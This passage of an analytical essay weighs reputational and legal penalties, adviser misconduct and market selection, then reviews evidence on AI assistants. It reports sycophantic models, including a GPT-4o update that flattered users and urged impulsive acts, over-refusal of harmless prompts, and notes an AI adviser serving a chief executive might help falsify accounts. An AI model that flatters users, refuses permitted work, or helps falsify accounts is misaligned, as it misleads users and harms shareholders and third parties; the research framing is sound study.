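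Armour, Mayer and Polo started with 341 announcements. They removed those about individuals or unlisted firms, those where the news had leaked, and those where other events could have moved the share price, which left 40. In 26 of these, the firm had wronged its customers or investors, for example by selling unsuitable mortgage products. In the other 14, it had harmed people it did not trade with, for example through weak checks against money laundering.

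| | Customers or investors harmed | Outsiders harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines and compensation, as a share of firm value | 0.31% | 0.19% |
| Reputational penalty, as a share of firm value | 2.31% | none detected |

Some of the offences against outsiders were technical. The banks HSBC and UBS each paid £100,000 for failing to report transactions properly, and people who don't mind that might still leave a bank that had done something much worse. But regulators don't seem to have regarded these cases as trivial, because fines alone were a larger share of firm value when outsiders were the victims (0.19%, against 0.13%). A more serious weakness is that there were only 14 cases, so the margin of error is wide enough to include a reputational loss of more than 1% of firm value.

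Armour and colleagues also considered whether R, the reputational loss, was just the profit firms lost by having to stop misbehaving. If so, it should have been larger for offences that clearly raised profits, such as selling unsuitable products, than for offences such as losing customers' data. It wasn't, but 26 cases are too few to be sure. They also cite Haslem, Hutton and Smith, who found smaller reputational losses in a large sample of lawsuits, perhaps because the sample included milder offences. The very large penalties may therefore apply only to misconduct serious enough for a regulator to act.

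### Why trading partners react and others don't

Karpoff's explanation is that people who trade with a firm fear being cheated next. When the public learned that BeechNut's apple juice for babies was coloured sugar water, parents had a reason to stop buying it even if they had no wish to punish the company. Similarly, investors who learn that a firm has lied in its accounts will pay less for its shares, and suppliers may refuse it credit. Karpoff (2020), in *The Future of Financial Fraud*, combines Becker's account of crime with Klein and Leffler's theory of how people keep agreements that no outsider enforces. In their theory, a firm that depends on repeat business keeps its promises because it would lose that business if it broke them.

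If this explanation is right, reputation should matter most to firms whose customers and suppliers rely on unwritten promises, such as a promise to still supply spare parts in ten years. Karpoff, Lee and Martin found that firms more dependent on such promises did lose more.

Victims who don't buy from a firm, such as people living downstream of its factory, can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere. The firm's customers could, but they don't fear being harmed themselves. As Karpoff and colleagues point out, when an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer, its customers have no direct reason to buy less if the plating is as good as ever.

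A firm that harms outsiders could still lose business in several ways. Customers may infer from the harm how the firm will treat them. In 1980 prosecutors charged the chemical company FMC with giving the government false data about a chemical it had released into a river in West Virginia. A customer might reasonably wonder whether FMC had falsified other information. Neighbours can also make it harder for a waste company with a bad record to find a site for its next incinerator.

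Customers and workers may also care about outsiders for moral reasons. But a shopper who joins a boycott bears all the inconvenience of shopping elsewhere, while one person's purchases hardly affect the company. Many who disapprove will therefore leave the boycott to others. A shopper who leaves a retailer over a hidden fee, however, saves money whatever others do, so customers can punish this kind of misconduct without organising.

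It is harder to judge whether investors disapprove of environmental harm, because a firm's share price can fall only because they expect fines. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) cites several studies to support the claim that investors may penalise firms that reveal poor environmental performance, but in one of them, by Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), legal costs were enough to explain the fall in share price. Eskildsen and colleagues found that investors with green preferences do make capital more expensive for polluters, but only slightly.

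If these reactions were common and strong, they would all show up in R, but the studies of polluters found no significant penalty on average. A few companies could still have suffered badly. The 2005 sample also ends before social media, which may have made boycotts easier to organise, although Brady, Evans and Wehrly found much the same result in later cases.

Trading with a firm doesn't protect people from its misconduct if they can't take their business elsewhere. *Environmental Violations in the Power Sector* (2024) reports that violations didn't affect power companies' operating income, and that consumers bore part of the burden through higher electricity prices. A household that can't easily change its supplier may pay some of the polluter's costs. A retailer could similarly hide a fee at less risk if it had no competitors nearby.

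### How much misconduct comes to light

Event studies begin with a news report, so they measure the penalty only for discovered misconduct. To know whether misconduct would pay, a firm also needs p, the chance of discovery, which is hard to estimate because researchers can't count undiscovered frauds.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, got round this problem by using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. About a fifth of large listed American companies had used Andersen. After the Enron scandal in 2001, its other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors searched these companies for the next scandal.

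Suppose this scrutiny exposed older frauds at 3% of Andersen's former clients, while ordinary scrutiny exposed them at 1% of other companies. If the two groups had cheated equally often, ordinary scrutiny caught at most 1/3 of frauds, because even the intense scrutiny probably missed some. The method fails if Andersen's clients had cheated more often than other companies, but earlier accounting research had found no sign that they were more dishonest.

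The real estimates ranged from 29% to 52%, depending on the measure of misconduct. Dyck, Morse and Zingales's best estimate was 33%, with a margin of error of 24% to 45%. They calculate that about 10% of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year. They use "fraud" loosely, since companies settled these cases out of court and nobody proved intent.

A detection rate of one in three makes the deterrent much weaker than the multiple of seven and a half suggests. Suppose a firm keeps each dollar of inflated value if nobody notices, and otherwise loses that dollar and another $3.08. False accounts then break even when

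(1 − p) × 1 = p × 3.08

which gives p = 25%. The best estimate of the real rate is above that, but the bottom of its range is not.

This calculation overstates the gain from cheating, because inflated value is not income. Only shareholders who sell in time benefit from it. Dyck and colleagues estimate that a fraud costs 25% of the firm's equity if it is detected and 11% if it isn't, because covering up a fraud is expensive. On those figures, shareholders lose in both cases. The managers may still gain, especially if they own few shares. An AI adviser that serves the shareholders should therefore warn against false accounts, but one that serves the chief executive personally may have a reason to help falsify them.

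Undiscovered cases also distort the measured penalties. Large frauds and spills are probably easier to notice than small ones, so the average penalty in these studies may overstate what a typical offender would face if caught. The samples of environmental violations came from the *Wall Street Journal*, which reports the newsworthy ones. If even these violations caused no measurable loss of reputation, a discharge reported only in a local paper is unlikely to cause one.

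### The hidden fee and the waste discharge in numbers

An example with invented figures shows how much these differences matter. Suppose the retailer and the factory are each worth $500 million, and each would gain $4 million from its plan and be fined $3 million if caught. The retailer's reputational penalty is 2.3% of its value, about what Armour and colleagues found when the victims were customers or investors. The factory's is zero. Each company has a one in three chance of being discovered. That figure comes from research on fraud, and the true rates for hidden fees and waste could be quite different.

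| | Hidden fee | Waste discharge |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, G | $4.0m | $4.0m |
| Legal penalty, F | $3.0m | $3.0m |
| Reputational penalty, R | $11.5m | $0 |
| Expected penalty, p(F + R) | $4.8m | $1.0m |
| Expected result for the firm | −$0.8m | +$3.0m |

An adviser that talks the retailer out of hiding the fee saves it $0.8 million, but one that talks the factory out of dumping its waste costs the factory $3 million. The factory would profit from dumping even if it were certain to be caught, because the fine is smaller than the gain.

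The retailer's result depends on the chance of discovery. Hiding the fee is profitable when that chance is below about 28%, so a fee that shoppers hardly ever notice could make money even though they are the ones paying it.

The factory's result depends more on the law. A legal penalty of 2.26% of the factory's value, the average in the 2005 study, would be $11.3 million, with an expected cost of about $3.8 million. Dumping would still pay, but by only $0.2 million. If the factory paid the penalty ten years later and could earn 8% a year in the meantime, the advantage would grow to about $2.3 million.

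A boycott could also make the plan unprofitable. With the original $3 million fine, this would happen if discovery cost the factory more than $9 million in lost business, or 1.8% of its value. Permanently losing a small share of its customers might be enough.

Regulators can make up for a missing reputational penalty with a larger fine. A harmful plan stops paying when

F > G/p − R

With the numbers in the table, a fine of just over $0.5 million would deter the retailer, but deterring the factory would take a fine of more than $12 million. VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets*, a column on the British study, also concludes that penalties should be much greater when the victims are outsiders. It notes that the penalties banks later paid for misconduct involving foreign exchange and LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, were far larger than any during the study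 period.

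## Whether competition removes dishonest advisers: evidence from human advice

Legal penalties and lost reputation can make a harmful plan unprofitable, but a scrupulous adviser gains from this only if clients notice and reward its refusals. The fourth premise is that they do. AI advisers are too new to have much of a record on this, but there is a long record for human advisers such as financial advisers, consultants, inspectors and auditors, who all sell their judgment to clients who can go elsewhere.

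The selection argument is that advisers who serve their clients badly will lose them. Whether this hurts enough depends on how much the bad service earned. If clients leave at a steady rate,

value of a client = yearly profit from the client / share of clients who leave each year

Suppose an honest adviser earns $1,000 a year from each client and loses 10% of clients each year. The average client then brings in $10,000 over the years. A dishonest adviser who earns $1,500 a year from each client by recommending products that pay a commission would make the same total if 15% of clients left each year. In this example, dishonesty is more profitable only if it drives away fewer than five extra clients in a hundred each year.

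Clients won't leave an adviser over bad advice they can't recognise or misconduct they never hear about. Those who do hear about misconduct will leave only if they object, and some clients are looking for an adviser who will commit it.

### Advice that clients can't judge

Bad investment advice can go unnoticed for a lifetime. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* cites a 2015 estimate by the US Council of Economic Advisers that eliminating advisers' conflicts of interest would raise returns on retirement accounts by one percentage point a year. Suppose a client's fund lags a cheap index fund by that much on average, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of five points. After n years the standard error of the average gap is 5/√n, so the gap becomes statistically significant, at twice its standard error, only after n = (2 × 5/1)² = 100 years.

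Clients could check the fees on the first day instead, but they would have to know that fees matter. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained people posing as clients to meet financial advisers. Some posed as investors who chased funds with high recent returns, a mistake that tends to earn advisers money. Others posed as investors with a well-diversified portfolio of low-fee index funds, which earns advisers very little. The advisers encouraged the return chasers and pushed expensive, actively managed funds even on those who held the index funds.

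*Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs* (Schoar, 2025) covers 456 of these visits in the Boston and New York areas. Advisers recommended actively managed funds in 50% of visits and index funds in 10%. They were about 40 percentage points more likely to discourage shoppers from continuing with index funds than from continuing to chase returns. Yet after 70% of the visits, the shoppers said they would go back to the adviser with their own money. The shoppers had been trained and told what to look for, so ordinary clients would probably be even less likely to leave.

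Clients may also prefer to hear what they already believe. In *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, Schoar and Sun (2025) showed participants a video that recommended either picking stocks or holding a low-cost, diversified portfolio. Participants rated advice more highly when it matched their earlier views, although both kinds of advice moved their beliefs. Those who knew more about finance mostly rejected the stock-picking advice, but either video strongly influenced those who knew less. The selection argument therefore works best for clients with more financial knowledge, who need advice less.

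Much of this bad advice may be sincere. In *Costly Financial Advice*, Linnainmaa used detailed records of advisers' own investments and found that most of them invest as their clients do. They chase returns, trade often and buy expensive funds, and they keep doing so after they leave the industry. Advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves, but differences in their beliefs explained most of the variation in how much they cost their clients. Removing every dishonest adviser would leave these mistakes in place, and clients who look for signs of dishonesty won't find any in a sincere adviser.

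### What competition does in theory

Advisers often don't point out a rival's bad advice to clients who can't recognise it, even though doing so could win those clients over. Gabaix and Laibson explain why in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*. In their example, a Hilton hotel room costs $100 to supply. Guests don't think about extras such as parking and phone calls when they book, but later spend $20 on them, and the extras cost the hotel nothing to provide. Competition pushes the advertised price down to $80, so the hotel just covers its costs.

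Now an honest rival opens. It charges $100 with everything included, and warns travellers about Hilton's extras. Travellers who listen realise they can book at Hilton for $80 and avoid the extras, for instance by bringing their own phone, an inconvenience equivalent to about $10. Hilton therefore costs them the equivalent of $90, compared with $100 at the honest hotel. The warning helps the travellers and costs Hilton money, but it brings the honest hotel no customers, so the honest hotel has no reason to give it.

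A financial adviser has a similar problem. Gabaix and Laibson point out that a fund company that explains how little stock picking achieves will lead customers to want index funds, on which it earns very little. A retailer's hidden fee could survive for the same reason, as long as informed shoppers can avoid it. If they can't, a shopper who learns about the fee has no reason to prefer the retailer that hides it, and an honest competitor has a better chance.

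In *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004), the economist Andrei Shleifer explains how competition can spread misconduct even among people who would rather behave well and are not unusually greedy. In his account, owners value ethical conduct but will give up less money for it when they are poorer, as with most things they enjoy. If one shoe manufacturer cuts its costs by hiring children, it can lower its prices, which reduces its competitors' profits. The competitors are then willing to give up less to avoid hiring children themselves. Some follow the first firm, and those that don't may go out of business.

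Shleifer rejects the reply that markets will eventually punish such firms, because "in the short run people want cheaper shoes" and a firm that waits for public opinion to change may not survive. He is still optimistic about the very long run, because competition makes societies richer, and richer societies are willing to pay more for ethical conduct and for governments that enforce it. That may well be right, but it happens over generations and partly through the law, so it gives little help to a scrupulous adviser that is losing clients this year.

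The economist Robert Frank gives the best case on the other side in *Ruthless Self-Interest Is Not a Good Business Strategy*. He asks readers to imagine losing an envelope with their name on it and $10,000 inside. Most people can think of a friend they feel sure would return it, although they have never seen that friend tested. If people can judge character this way, honest people will get jobs that depend on trust, and this can make up for the money they lose by not cheating.

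Frank argues that firms can benefit in the same way, and that their largest advantage is in hiring. Most people want to go home feeling that they did something useful, or at least no harm. *What price the moral high ground?* compares a job writing advertisements for a product that causes serious health problems with a job writing them for a charity. If both jobs paid the same, the charity would have too many applicants, so the harmful job has to pay more. In a large sample of college graduates, even crude measures of a job's moral satisfaction explained more of the differences in pay than the usual measures of education and experience did.

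A responsible firm can therefore survive if its savings on wages and the extra business that trust brings cover the cost of behaving responsibly. This is plausible for a firm whose staff can see what it does. An AI adviser earns no salary, so its developer could save only on the wages of the people who build it. The trust that Frank describes also comes from knowing somebody well, whereas the mystery shoppers were mostly willing to trust advisers after a single meeting.

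Competition may reduce misconduct in some markets and increase it in others. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, observes that thousands of British firms sold payment protection insurance, and many sold it to people it didn't suit, while the LIBOR scandal involved a panel of at most 18 banks. In the paper's model, the effect depends on how firms respond to a new competitor. If they cut prices to win customers back, profit margins shrink and misconduct tends to rise. It tends to fall if they raise prices and concentrate on their most loyal customers.

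These results assume that managers weigh the harm calmly. Some misconduct provokes immediate revulsion, which the model treats as a fixed loss of utility for a manager who does any of it. In a market with many small firms, no firm earns enough from such misconduct to outweigh that loss, so none engages in it. Thanassoulis conjectures that money laundering provokes this revulsion and that selling people unsuitable products usually doesn't.

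### Forty-five experiments on one question

Laboratory experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour have produced conflicting results. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues therefore invited teams to each design an experiment to answer the question. Ninety-five teams submitted designs, and the organisers ran 45 of them online, randomly assigning 18,123 participants among them.

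In one design, participants solved puzzles and reported their own scores, earning £0.10 for each correct answer they claimed. Half also competed for a £0.70 bonus, which they won by reporting a higher score than a randomly chosen opponent. The team measured how much each group exaggerated. Other teams measured donations to charity or generosity towards other participants.

Across all 45 designs, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by an average of 0.086 standard deviations. If behaviour is normally distributed in both groups, a randomly chosen person who had competed would behave better than one who hadn't about 48% of the time. The organisers published their analysis plan in advance and reported every design, so publication bias can't explain the result. But the effect wasn't statistically significant in the half of the designs that other teams rated more highly. In a few designs,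 the two groups also dropped out at different rates, which may have exaggerated the average.

The effect also varied widely between designs. After allowing for chance, the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.17, twice the size of the average. If these effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs out of ten. Two researchers who each ran a different one of these experiments could easily have reached opposite conclusions, even with a very large number of participants.

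In an article for The Conversation (2023), one team reported a result that resembles Shleifer's theory. People who lost its number-guessing contest became more dishonest afterwards, by 0.34 standard deviations, while the winners didn't change. The team found this pattern after looking at the results, and nobody had yet repeated it, so it is suggestive at most.

These experiments test whether competing changes how people behave. Nobody in them went bankrupt or lost a client, so the experiments can't show whether competition removes dishonest firms from a market. But the small average effect suggests that if competition spreads misconduct in real markets, it does so mainly through what clients reward and which firms survive, and much less by making the people involved less ethical.

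### Advisers with a record

The best evidence on whether competition removes dishonest advisers comes from the United States, where the disciplinary records of financial advisers are public. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) followed all 1.2 million people registered as advisers between 2005 and 2015. They counted only serious entries as misconduct, such as regulatory offences and disputes that ended in the customer's favour. About 7% of advisers had such a record. The median payment to a customer was $40,000 and the average was $550,000.

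Employers do punish misconduct. Roughly half of the advisers who committed it had left their jobs by the following year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who left found another job in the industry within a year. These figures imply that about seven in ten offenders were still working as advisers roughly a year later. Roughly a third of advisers with a record had offended more than once, and past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

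The firms that rehired advisers with misconduct records paid less, employed more people with such records and were less likely to dismiss someone for a new offence. At Oppenheimer & Co. more than one adviser in seven had a record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Egan and colleagues suggest that some firms specialise in misconduct and serve customers who don't know that the records exist or how to read them, while others use a clean reputation to attract customers who do. Misconduct was more common at firms with retail customers, and in counties with more elderly and fewer educated residents.

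This kind of selection sorts advisers into different firms but leaves the dishonest ones in business. The pattern is better supported than the explanation for it. Misconduct was also more common in wealthy counties, where there is more money to take, and elderly customers may be more likely to complain. The difference between counties is also modest. About 1.07% of advisers committed misconduct each year in counties with below-average incomes and education, against 0.90% in counties that were better off on both.

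Gelman and Shoham, in *Misconduct and Market Implications of Honest Advisers' Decisions*, find that advisers with clean records are more likely to leave a firm when misconduct there rises, and that they move to firms that tolerate less of it. Misconduct by colleagues damages an adviser's own reputation. The finding supports Frank's view that bad firms find it harder to keep good staff. But the departures also leave fewer people at the bad firm who might object to misconduct or report it, and its customers don't necessarily leave with the honest advisers.

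Clients who can see advisers' records should pay more for an adviser with a clean one, which gives young advisers a reason to behave. In *Ethics and Trust in the Market for Financial Advisors*, Gervais and Thanassoulis (2025) use a model to show how an investment fund can overcome this incentive. The fund pays advisers to steer clients towards it, with commissions high enough to outweigh the future pay that a clean record would bring. When regulators get better at catching misconduct, a clean record becomes more valuable, so the fund raises its commissions. Misconduct falls only when detection is so good that the necessary commissions would cost the fund too much.

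Britain has banned such commissions. Gervais and Thanassoulis cite a report that 92% of new retail investment there goes into passive funds, which track an index, while 89% of retail investment in Luxembourg, where the ban doesn't apply, has gone into active funds. The two countries differ in many other ways, and in the model a ban also harms clients who need a specialised fund. Still, the contrast suggests that who pays the adviser can matter more than whether clients are free to leave.

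### Clients who want the misconduct

In all these cases the client is the victim, so better information would help an honest adviser. It would hurt an honest adviser when the client wants something improper. Drivers whose cars fail an emissions test have to pay for repairs, while the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which testing station the driver uses.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett et al., 2013) analyzes 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 privately run stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Drivers could easily judge the service, since a car either passes or doesn't, and they rewarded lenient inspectors. The researchers couldn't watch individual inspectors cheat, so they inferred leniency from the test results, but the loss of customers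 whose cars failed is direct evidence of the pressure to be lenient.

State rules limited what the stations could charge, which may be an important part of the explanation. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, argue that competition needn't lower ethical standards even when customers prefer lower ones, provided that prices can adjust. In a simple version of their model, a supplier chooses a price p and a level of strictness a to maximise

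[p − c + αW(a)] × D(p + φ(a))

Here c is the cost of each sale, W(a) is the benefit of strictness to other people, and α is how much the supplier cares about that benefit. Strictness costs the customer φ(a), so the number of sales, D, depends on the price plus that cost. The best choice of a satisfies

αW′(a) = φ′(a)

where the two sides are the value to the supplier, and the cost to the customer, of being slightly stricter. D has dropped out of the equation, and D is where competition enters. A strict supplier with many rivals would lose more customers, but it can keep them by cutting its price to match the extra inconvenience. It also has less to lose, since competition has already reduced the profit on each sale.

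A testing station that can't lower its price to make up for strict tests can attract drivers only by being lenient, so more competition lowers standards. Dewatripont and Tirole find the same problem for suppliers with unusually high standards. If competition has already pushed prices close to cost, such a supplier would lose money at the discount needed to keep its customers, so it has to behave more like its rivals to survive. Their result is reassuring about ordinary suppliers, but an adviser that turns down profitable work is likely to be one of the exceptions. They also hold the set of suppliers fixed, so the result doesn't show whether less scrupulous suppliers would grow faster.

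Credit ratings raise a similar problem. A company that issues bonds usually pays for its own rating and wants a high one, while the investors who rely on the rating want an accurate one. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied the growth of Fitch, a third agency, in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting which companies would default. Bae, Kang and Wang disputed this in 2015, finding that the link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings disappeared when they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. Credit ratings are therefore weaker evidence than the emissions tests.

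Management consultants are the closest human equivalent of the AI adviser in the factory example, because clients hire them to find ways of making more money. McKinsey advised Purdue Pharma on how to sell more of its opioid painkiller OxyContin during an epidemic of addiction and overdoses. According to the US Department of Justice, Purdue paid McKinsey about $93 million between 2004 and 2019. McKinsey later agreed to pay about $1.53 billion in total, more than 16 times those fees: about $573 million to a group of American states, $230 million to local governments and school districts, $78 million to health insurers and benefit plans, and $650 million to the federal government.

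In hindsight the work was a terrible bargain, but the partners had to decide beforehand. Even if all $93 million had been profit, the work would have lost money on average if the chance of such penalties was above 6%. If the penalties came ten years after the fees and McKinsey could earn 8% a year in the meantime, that threshold rises to about 13%. The partners had some reason to think that the real chance was lower. When federal prosecutors announced their settlement in 2024, they described it as the first time a management consultancy had faced criminal responsibility for advice that led a client to commit a crime. (The comparison is also a little unfair to McKinsey, since some of the settlements covered its work for other opioid makers, whose fees aren't in the $93 million.)

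Courts and prosecutors imposed these costs. McKinsey is a private partnership with no share price, so nobody can calculate its reputational penalty in the usual way. But its revenue was reportedly about $16 billion in 2023, higher than before the first settlement. A company that wants to sell more of its product has little reason to avoid a consultant for being too effective at raising sales.

### Changing who pays the auditor

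An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when clients can no longer choose a lenient auditor. Large polluting factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo and colleagues had independent teams repeat the measurements. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

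For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent other teams to recheck some of the readings, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under these terms were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer buy a favorable report.

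Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully for the plants under the new one, so a shortage of honest auditors can't fully explain the old system's false reports. The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of the fee, the rechecks and the bonus. But all of these changes made an auditor's income depend less on pleasing the factory. A factory that chooses and pays for its own AI adviser has the same power over it that the Gujarat factories had over their auditors under the old system.

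## What users reward in an AI assistant

Individual users choose their AI assistants too. When a user describes a plan that would hurt someone else, an assistant can flatter the user by calling the plan reasonable, refuse to help, or warn about the harm and then help anyway. Users react very differently to these responses. How often an assistant gives one of them is a poor guide to how often it gives the others. An assistant that never refuses may still give frank warnings, and one that often refuses may flatter its users about everything else. Most of the evidence concerns individuals. Business customers, who have lawyers and reputations to think about, may choose differently.

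### Flattery

Sycophancy is an assistant's habit of telling users what they want to hear, which is different from deceiving them on the orders of the business that deploys the assistant. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of sycophancy in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

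In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read either a reply that endorsed the poster's behaviour or one that agreed with the forum, without learning the forum's verdict. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that was either flattering or critical.

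| Effect of flattery, compared with criticism | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Yet participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. In the two experiments for which Cheng and colleagues give percentages, participants also trusted the flattering AI 6 to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. The other person in the dispute has no say in which assistant the user chooses, so an assistant can win users at other people's expense.

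The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the critical chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few developers would sell an assistant like that. Even so, the gap in intended reuse was only about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. If that gap is 13% of the critical chatbot's score, the score was about 4.7, above the midpoint. Users clearly preferred the flattering chatbot, but many seemed willing to go back to one that had just condemned their behaviour.

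Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models available in 2025 and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In disputes where the Reddit forum had blamed the user, the models sided with the user 51% of the time. Newer models may flatter less, but users will probably still prefer flattery.

### How ratings shape a model

A developer can produce a sycophantic model without intending to. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains ChatGPT by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them on things such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them, and training then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

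Suppose there are only two signals, quality and user approval, and that approval has a weight of w:

score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

A frank answer scores 0.80 for quality and 0.60 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.70 and 0.75. The overall score is a weighted average, where w is the weight on approval and the rest goes to quality. The frank answer scores higher overall when w is 0.3, at 0.740 against 0.715, but the flattering answer scores higher when w is 0.5, at 0.725 against 0.700.

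These gaps look small, but training can magnify them. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the ideal result is

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(difference in score / b)

where b measures how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If the model was equally likely to give either answer and b is 0.01, it ends up flattering 8% of the time when w is 0.3 and 92% of the time when w is 0.5. Users who only slightly prefer flattery can therefore end up with a model that flatters them nearly always.

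Something like this probably happened at OpenAI in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

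OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it. The company's automated tests also looked good, although none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the positive results and finished releasing the update on 25 April. Three days later it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

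OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and the update changed several things at once, so the ratings may not have been the main cause of the problem. Still, users' approval helped get the model released, and OpenAI withdrew it despite that approval.

### Refusals

The most direct evidence on refusals comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, see answers from two models, and pick the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these contests. An ethical refusal cites safety, law or morality, while a technical refusal cites a limit on the model's abilities or information. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025), two AI models judged the same contests.

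| Response | Wins, judged by users | Wins, judged by GPT-4o | Wins, judged by Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 38% | 46% | 49% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 31% | 27% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers. This comparison resembles a market in which users can switch assistants instantly and at no cost.

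Users were right to reject some of these refusals. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects potentially harmful content, did not flag 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. The unflagged prompts included harmless jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 7% of contests over unflagged prompts, 11% over flagged prompts, and 15% over prompts about illegal activity. Users were therefore more tolerant when the model had a good reason to refuse, but they still rarely preferred the refusal.

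AI judges declared fewer ties than people did, which explains part of the difference between them. With ties excluded, ethical refusals won about 14% of contests judged by people, 38% of those judged by GPT-4o and 32% of those judged by Llama, so most of the difference remains. Pasch attributes it to the AI judges' training, in which developers had rewarded safe behaviour. Developers also use AI judges to train new models, so users' dislike of refusals does not necessarily shape a model's behaviour directly, although developers still have to sell the model to those users.

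A refusal's wording also matters. Among ethical refusals, those one standard deviation longer had a win rate about nine percentage points higher, possibly because they gave reasons or suggested alternatives. But in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of refusals by several models, 23% of refusals gave no reason and 70% gave an ethical reason, the kind that Arena users punished most. Few included an apology or other softening language.

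Technical refusals often respond to questions that the rival model may not be able to answer either, such as today's gold price, so they face weaker competition. Pretending to be unable to help therefore wouldn't necessarily please users, and it would deceive them.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining refusals makes users more satisfied. Each of the 599 participants rated 18 exchanges with an assistant that never refused, refused occasionally or refused often. Some refusals came with an explanation, for example that the assistant had found conflicting information. Explanations made people more satisfied with occasional refusals but not with frequent ones. Participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals, even though they rated the made-up answers as less accurate than the true ones.

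Nahar and colleagues found no sign that users trust an assistant's other answers more when it refuses some questions, as they might if refusals made it seem careful. Participants rated the answers of an assistant that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of one that never did. The assistant refused because it lacked knowledge, however, and people might draw a different conclusion about one that refuses on principle.

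### Warnings that come with help

Arena users penalized models much less for raising an ethical concern and then answering than for refusing on ethical grounds. Answers that raised a concern won 38% of their contests, slightly more than ordinary answers did, but only because some of their opponents had refused. They won 27% of their contests against ordinary answers. After adjusting for length and other differences, Pasch estimated that an ethical warning lowered an answer's chance of winning by 7 percentage points, compared with 37 points for an ethical refusal.

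*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), an experiment on how people react to different kinds of refusal, had similar results. Of these, participants reacted worst to direct refusals and least badly to partial help, though they preferred full help to both. The kind of response explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants thought it was, while the user's intent explained only 0.04%. They seem to have judged the assistant's ethics much more by whether it helped than by what the user was planning.

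On this evidence, users reward agreement, mildly penalise a warning that comes with useful help, and heavily penalise refusal. An assistant that warned the retailer about the hidden fee and then designed the checkout page would lose few customers because of the warning. But Pasch's category covers any ethical concern, including risks to the users themselves, such as gambling. Users might be less receptive to a warning about harm to people downstream of a factory, because heeding it would mean giving something up for strangers.

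### Whether people act on the advice

A popular assistant that warns users and then helps them could still prevent a good deal of harm if warnings changed what people did. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2024), participants rolled a die in private and reported the result, earning more money for higher reports. Some first read advice that encouraged either honesty or lying. The advice to lie made people more dishonest, but the advice to be honest had no detectable effect. It made no difference whether a person or a language model had written the advice, or whether participants knew which.

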